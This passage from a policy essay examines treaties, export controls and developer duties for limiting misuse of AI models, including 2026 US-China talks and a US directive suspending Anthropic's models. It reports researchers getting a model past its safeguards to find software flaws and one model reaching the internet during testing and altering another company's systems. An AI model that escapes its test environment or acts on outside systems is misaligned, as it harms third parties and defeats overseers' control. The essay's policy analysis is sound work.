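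*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how a treaty on chips might verify limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and their owners would keep records of the training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records. They would also need to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

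The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Member states would ban AI training that uses more than a set amount of computing and would place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost very roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would visit universities and medium-sized companies as well as large data centres. The institute mainly worries that developers will lose control of a superintelligent system, but such thorough monitoring would also make it harder for a private group to train a dangerous model.

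The information and AI security measures fit closed models best. Guarding weights does not help once a developer publishes them, and users can then remove the model's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that open-weight models increase the risk of misuse. To address this, a non-proliferation regime would have to restrict publication, which demands much more of governments and companies than better security does.

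### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Any such regime would need the United States and China, whose companies make most of the leading models. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan, an American participant in an unofficial dialogue between experts from the two countries, suggests a modest start. The two governments could agree on common limits on how much models help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks, so that criminals could not switch to the laxer country's models. They could also share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and open a hotline, which would help if, for example, a group attacked one country and made it look like the other's work.

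In 2026 the US and Chinese governments took up parts of this agenda, though officials described their plans in broader terms than the published texts. During the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Officials were then worried about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found serious and previously unknown flaws in software. Bessent added that the United States would write its own practices and values into the standards and then "roll those out to the world". Asked what guardrails he had discussed with Xi Jinping, President Trump replied, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails,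 Nvidia's chips with Xi*). The Next Web noted that the meeting produced no signed AI text. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed on an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI.

At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by or in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely. Neither passage mentions non-state actors. The White House version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House reported that both sides had agreed to the term, but the Chinese version refers to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it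 was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

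ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed on the value of at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. That agreement covers the two militaries and does not address misuse by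 private actors.

The governments have formally set up talks and a channel, but they have not published a definition of an incident, a shared standard for models or any duty to keep AI from non-state actors.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue against an arms-control negotiation. They want technical experts from the two countries to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. Each country would adopt safeguards for its own reasons, without waiting for a concession from the other. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had made that commitment conditional on the other's consent. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, to seek agreements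 that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. They also think it is too early to draw the red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo has suggested, including on use by non-state actors.

MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts work on making open-weight models more secure, but would not use the talks to press China to restrict them. Chinese companies publish almost all their models, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold those companies back. American policy also favours open models. MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about what the two governments will accept, but their proposal would leave non-state actors free to download whatever companies in either country publish.

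### Where the comparison with uranium holds

Besides being scarce and detectable, bomb material cannot be copied, so a theft leaves the stock short. Somebody who steals a model's weights makes a copy and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the stock will find nothing missing.

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence scholar who replies to Chan in the Brookings collection, expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology or other traditional weapons. He writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprints that make arms control easier, and cites the failure to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. He does not think the effort is hopeless, and supports screening people who seek advanced DNA synthesis tools and "societal verification" of what leading scientists are doing.

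But the most advanced chips are scarce too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with uranium, which governments could control to regulate nuclear technology. Very few companies can make these chips, most of the production is in Taiwan, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can find data centres that large. O'Hanlon's point is right about the computers on which people use models, but much weaker for the data centres where companies train the best ones.

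A treaty on chips could limit who trains the next leading model, but it would do little to limit who runs an already public model on a gaming card or a rented machine. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from decade to decade, whereas better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing. Inspectors who wanted to keep that ability rare would have to keep lowering the treaty's computing limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

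Model weights are more like germs than uranium, because germs and weights are both easy to copy once someone has a sample. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure with anthrax suggests that lack of skill has held private groups back at least as much as law has. Chan worries that AI will supply that skill by guiding untrained people through the work. That possibility is the best argument for extending the treaties. Where a model would help someone make a nerve agent or a pathogen, the law already forbids the weapon, and governments would only need to agree to restrict access to the help as well.

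Hacking is harder to fit into the scheme. Resolution 1540 can outlaw private possession because nobody needs a private nuclear weapon, but many people have good reasons to own a capable AI model, including engineers who defend networks against hackers. Governments could borrow the chemical convention's test and punish people who hold a model for a criminal purpose. But police would rarely learn the purpose before the crime, and most countries already punish the hacking itself.

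A rule against publishing the most capable models would avoid that problem because it would apply to a few developers rather than millions of users. Almost every country with a capable developer would have to take part. A state outside the nuclear treaty can build bombs for itself, but a single developer in a state outside an AI treaty could publish weights for the whole world. The Security Council could in principle bind every state, as it did in 2004, but the United States and China each have a veto, and neither has shown any wish to use the Council this way.

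Countries without leading AI companies would also expect something in return. Members of the nuclear treaty gave up the bomb in exchange for access to civilian technology. An AI treaty that reserved the best chips and models for a few rich countries would struggle to win the near-universal membership it needed. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, insists that cooperation on AI misuse should add to poorer countries' capacity and must not become "technological exclusion". He also doubts that promises between states are enough, because companies, researchers and individual developers all work across borders. He looks to the networks of laboratories and officials that watch for epidemics as a partial model.

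### The treaties applied to the two cases

In the drone case, the three weapons treaties and Resolution 1540 do not apply as long as the group uses ordinary explosives. If it loaded a drone with a toxic chemical, it would commit a crime under the laws that the chemical convention and the resolution require, and the police could arrest its members for possessing the chemical before anyone flew the drone. A treaty on advanced chips would not help, because target-recognition software for a small drone runs on a cheap processor far below any limit that anyone has proposed. Governments could agree to outlaw private possession of armed drones that choose their own targets. That might give police grounds to act against a supplier who knew what the group was building, but the members are already breaking the law by taking up arms, so another offence would be unlikely to deter them.

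In the model case, Resolution 1540 does not apply because software for breaking into networks is not a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The hackers need few chips, so an inventory of high-end chips would probably miss them, and they don't need to steal weights that anyone can download. Of the proposals for AI, only a limit on publication could have stopped them, and only if it had been in force in the developer's country before the release. If the hackers instead asked the same model to help them make sarin, the attempt alone would be a crime in a country that had carried out its duties under the resolution.

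## The view that export controls work at the right chokepoint

Export controls put duties on private exporters, whereas the weapons treaties put them on governments. Supporters of export controls accept that officials cannot license a file that anyone can download, so they want to control an earlier chokepoint, such as the making of advanced chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The United States has tried export controls on advanced chips, the weights of closed models and, in June 2026, access to a finished model.

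### How officials decide on a licence

In most licensing systems, decisions depend on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and the State Department licenses weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An American company that wants to sell a computer-controlled machine tool abroad first compares it with the technical limits on the Commerce Control List. A tool that cuts more precisely than the limit is a listed item. Its entry gives the reasons for control, such as nuclear proliferation, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. The same tool might need a licence for China but not for Canada.

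The company must also check who is buying. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security risk, and sales to them can need a licence even when sales of the same item to others do not. Catch-all rules cover items that are not on any control list. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), these can include software and technology meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. An exporter usually needs a licence under these rules only if it knows of the forbidden use or the government has told it. In the United States, BIS can notify a single company through a confidential "is-informed" letter.

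When a company applies for a licence, BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments. A 1995 executive order gives them 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president. BIS also sets a general policy for each kind of sale, which can be a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial.

Software and know-how are harder to classify than machine tools. SIPRI explains that controls generally cover software only if someone specially designed or modified it for a listed item, and technology only if a listed item needs it to reach the controlled level of performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the second test. A model that an arms maker trains on its own labelled images of tanks is much easier to classify. Enforcement is also harder, because a company can send a model abroad without going through customs.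 Officials have to look for violations afterwards, with audits and digital forensics.

Countries' export control lists are similar largely because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. It has a small secretariat in Vienna and no inspectors. Members revise the lists and tell one another about some of the sales they approve or refuse. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, so a buyer refused by one member can try another.

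After the attacks of September 2001, the members added the aim of keeping arms and dual-use goods from terrorist groups, but they kept the same method. A terrorist group does not apply for a licence, so the controls work against it only if an exporter or an official notices who the real buyer is.

Membership is another weakness. China does not belong to the Arrangement, though it has export controls of its own. Russia is a member and can block any addition to the control lists, because members act by consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have adopted matching controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for the whole group.

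### Why open weights fall outside the rules

Two general notes in the Wassenaar dual-use list remove most public material from control. One exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software made available without restrictions on its further dissemination other than copyright. The other exempts public-domain technology and basic scientific research. The European Union put the same notes into the annex of its 2021 dual-use regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The published-information exclusion in section 734.7 of the EAR has much the same effect. Technology and software generally fall outside the regulations once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for instance on an open website. The exclusion exists because controlling what a foreign buyer can read in a library would achieve nothing, and scientists could hardly work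 if they needed a licence for each article.

A developer that posts open weights for anyone to download and pass on has published them under section 734.7, so its own decision excludes them from the licensing system. Some developers attach terms that forbid certain uses or make later users accept the same conditions, and a lawyer could argue that these terms restrict dissemination. BIS did not take that position in its 2025 rule on weights.

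### Encryption code and printable guns

The United States has narrowed the exclusion twice. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The State Department meanwhile allowed exports of a printed book that contained encryption source code, but not of a disk holding the same code. So PGP's supporters printed its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

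In late 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules exempted published information but made an exception for encryption source code. The code needed a licence even if its author posted it on a public website, although printed copies did not. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the system as a restraint on speech, and a federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code if they told officials where it was. In 2021 BIS dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard methods.

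The dispute over guns began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department told the group to remove the files while the department considered whether they were controlled technical data. Wilson complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites. In 2018 the Trump administration settled a lawsuit with him and agreed to let him publish, but a group of states persuaded a federal judge to block the settlement.

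In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's rules and added an exception to section 734.7. A person now needs a licence to post a file online if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it as is to make a working firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver.

BIS could write a similar exception for model weights, because the firearms clause depends on what a file can do as well as whether the public can read it. The exception would have to take effect before the weights are first posted. The Liberator files are still easy to find, and encryption controls became much less useful once programmers abroad could write equivalent software. But a capable hobbyist can design a pistol or write an encryption program, whereas few organisations can train a leading AI model. American courts might still reject a rule on publishing weights, because it is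 unclear whether weights are speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration chose not to touch published weights. In January 2025, a week before it left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the control list for the first time. A company that wanted to send weights abroad would have worked through four steps:

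1. **Count the computing used in training.** The rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. That is roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in three months.
2. **Check whether the weights are public.** Open-weight models were exempt however much computing had gone into them.
3. **Compare the model with the best open one.** A closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model was exempt too.
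4. **Look at the recipient.** Companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries could generally receive controlled weights without a licence. For most others, BIS would presume denial.

BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time was trained with about 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. The exempt category would grow if any developer in any country published a stronger open-weight model, because every closed model below that level would drop out of the controls.

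This was reasonable for an export control, because requiring a licence for a model weaker than one anyone can download for free would protect nobody. But it meant that the rule addressed rival governments and companies that might obtain secret weights, not criminals who use public ones.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to begin complying with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts that statement with what the department did thirteen months later.

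### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

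On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

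Lutnick's letter rested on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That section is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreign national, including Canadians. The Commerce Department had often sent is-informed letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

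It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. BIS advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside the controls if the user receives no technology or source code. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights.

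The government's most promising reply is that access to a model might leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rule exempts ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from one to its source code.

Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such tricks, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic's later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic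 had a commercial interest in that result, but the letter had given no details to compare with it.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web reported that it asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the statute. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure therefore regained access first, to the version with fewer safeguards, while ordinary customers still could not use Fable 5.

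On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the lawsuit had little left to stop. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

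The directive worked better as a threat than as an export control. Within three weeks it had led to a technical fix, and Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about serious safeguard failures. OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

A more general system has since grown out of an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. By October, Conner (2026) described the result in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. Whatever its legal form, the system is easiest to apply to companies that keep their models on their own servers and can switch them off.

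### Chip controls as the test

Advanced chips come closer to an ideal chokepoint than anything else in AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the best AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of these chips and the machines that make them. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the policy, moving license applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026).

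The amount of smuggling is one measure of how well the controls work. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records such sales. For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for the final training run of its V3 model, though earlier experiments would have needed more. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least a billion dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Both smuggling figures predate the January 2026 change, which gives some buyers a legal way to get chips.

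Buyers can also rent restricted chips through cloud services instead of importing them. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* described companies tied to American adversaries doing this. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals. The bill was still pending in Congress in June 2026, which Mayer Brown took as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power.

The controls have not stopped China from producing strong models. DeepSeek reportedly trained an open-weight model released in 2024 on chips it had stockpiled before the first restrictions, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that the gap between the United States and China narrowed during three years of restrictions, and that the restrictions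 may have pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. They also cite the platform OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. But customers choose models partly on price, so that share is weak evidence of ability. The narrowing gap doesn't show that the controls failed either, because China might have caught up sooner without them.

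Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Delay may still help against misuse by private groups. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so if chip shortages slow their developers by some months, dangerous abilities become freely downloadable some months later, and defenders can use closed models to repair software in the meantime. This benefit is indirect, because the policy is aimed at a rival state, and it is hard to measure.

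Chip controls would do much less against the groups themselves. A smuggled shipment that meets 1 per cent of a national AI industry's demand hardly weakens the policy, but it would be far more than any criminal gang needs.

### Defenders, model outputs and foreign rivals

Export controls can also hinder defensive work. In 2013 the Wassenaar members listed tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. Security researchers feared that they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. BIS dropped its first draft of the American rule after hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The Anthropic directive revived the problem on a larger scale by cutting off, for two weeks, the defensive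 organisations that Mythos 5 was meant for. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more broadly that governments should keep a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely.

In biology, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in parts of biology. To learn how serious the risk is, testers must try to get dangerous answers out of a model. If an answer contains controlled know-how about a pathogen, showing it to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export, so a cautious company may test less or leave foreign experts out. Khawam supports controls at chosen chokepoints, but his part in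 this paper shows that he does not defend every control. Regulators could write an exemption for safety testing into the rules, as the change to the intrusion software entry suggests.

Licensing is also hard to apply to model outputs. It assumes that an exporter knows what it is sending and to whom, but a chatbot writes new text on request for people its owner cannot reliably identify. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

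The same analysis concludes that, for a closed model, the company that runs it is probably the exporter, and that civil penalties can apply even when a user has tricked the model. The exclusion for published information offers only partial protection, because a model can combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody has published, and because an answer to one user is not a publication. Deciding whether a single document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the reader's nationality, so companies cannot do this for each reply. If they blocked every topic on the control lists, their models would be much less useful to engineers and students. The proposed solution is for government to set strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, and to take account of what foreign models already provide. This seems workable only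 for closed models.

Foreign developers can also publish what American rules restrict. The day after the June directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the directive can explain at most the timing and the sales pitch. In July Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and eleven days later it released the weights of the model, which independent measures put within one generation of the American frontier, according to Sharma (2026) in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* suggests asking whether a restriction on one provider controls the capability or only affects who can get it easily. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique was clearly a case where a restriction only affects ease of access. A restriction could matter a good deal for an ability that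 only one or two closed models have, until others catch up.

Supporters can answer that governments could restrict foreign publication. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks China has not decided whether to restrict them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. If both governments restricted the release of their most capable models, even for selfish reasons, the published-information exclusion would apply to much less, though open releases continue for now.

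Whatever chokepoint they target, export controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. Even a rule that stopped every foreign download would not stop citizens from misusing a domestic model at home. Just Security makes this point about proposals to license open models, which would also end open access by requiring developers to check their customers' identities.

### The controls applied to the two cases

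In the drone case, the armed group buys hobby drones from retailers. If the retailers are in its own country, there is no export to license. Even a foreign seller would usually need no licence, because most hobby drones fall below the size and range limits on the control lists. A catch-all rule could apply if the group's country is under a UN arms embargo and the seller knows the drones are for fighting, but a buyer who orders two at a time under a private name gives the seller little reason to suspect this. Anyone can download the target-recognition software for free, so the published-information exclusion covers it. If the programmer had instead adapted it privately for the group, a licensing officer could reasonably treat it as specially modified for military use, and sending it abroad without a licence would be an offence.

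Export controls cover even less of the model case. The hackers download published weights, and neither they nor the developer needs a licence. The 2025 rule would have exempted the model because it was open. A control could have helped only before publication, either through an exception like the one for printable guns or by slowing the developer's access to chips.

If the hackers had used a closed model instead, an order like the one to Anthropic would have barred the group's foreign members, provided the company could identify them. Any American member could still have logged in for the rest.

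## The view that duties belong on companies that publish, host and sell

Supporters of this fourth approach want governments to regulate gatekeepers, private companies that control a step in obtaining or using a capability. A developer decides whether to publish a model, a website stores the file, a cloud provider rents out computers that can run it, and other firms sell drones or make DNA to order. Unlike an export control, a law that binds a company can cover all its customers, at home as well as abroad. A government that cannot identify the person misusing a product can still fine a company with offices and a bank account. Governments already use this method against money laundering by requiring banks to check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

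dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog of the software developer Dries Buytaert, compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls that decision. Buytaert wants similar layers for AI and thinks governments should rarely block a release outright.

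### The developer's decision to publish

Unlike a barman, who can see that a customer is drunk, the developer of an open-weight model never meets its users, so duties on the developer have to apply before it publishes the model.

The main duty proposed is testing. Testers of a closed model can check whether its safeguards hold, but testers of an open-weight model also need to know what it can do once someone has removed them. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy fell short of the company's own threshold for high risk. No American law required OpenAI to run the test or act on the result.

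Test results could also determine how openly a developer releases a model. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system, in which a model is opened only when there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. A developer might first sell access through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them if nothing alarming emerged. It could stop at any step before the last. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while watching for misuse.

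But developers don't share a standard for these decisions. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They add that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal standard. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from some of the documentation if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

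That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Biden administration's 2025 rule on weights. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, though this would not delete the copies people already have.

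A computing threshold can miss strong models that developers train efficiently. Outside estimates put DeepSeek's V3 at about a third of the EU threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it. A developer with no business in Europe has little reason to fear a fine. People who modify a model also mostly avoid a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines generally apply those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes far less.

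In the United States, a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

### The American review of new models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a federal review of some AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order does not authorise any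 mandatory licence for publishing a model. Its language is firmest about users, directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

On 4 August officials described the resulting framework to the leading AI companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exclude open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report on the same meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, added that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

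The position soon shifted. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models in its testing framework once they reached the level of the best models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had kept the framework secret, so outsiders could not check whether it had included them.

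Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July against limits on open weights. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign but said that it too opposed a ban. Masnick dismisses this claim, arguing that the restrictions Anthropic wanted would remove what makes open models useful.

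MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far in winning open models an exemption. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse that version from the same testing.

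Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that users can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is a weak answer, since a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse and stop it. A better reason to review open models is that reviewers can test a copy with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did, and the government can act before the weights are public.

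MacCarthy accepts that a review would need the power to ban models that fail it. The June order rules out that power, so Congress would have to grant it. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, urging lawmakers to make the review mandatory.

### Chinese models and Beijing's policy

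Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American law doesn't bind the developers. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed controls on the companies that use these models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results of the chairs' seven-month investigation, which looked at the travel platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor.

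Use of these models is hard to trace. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

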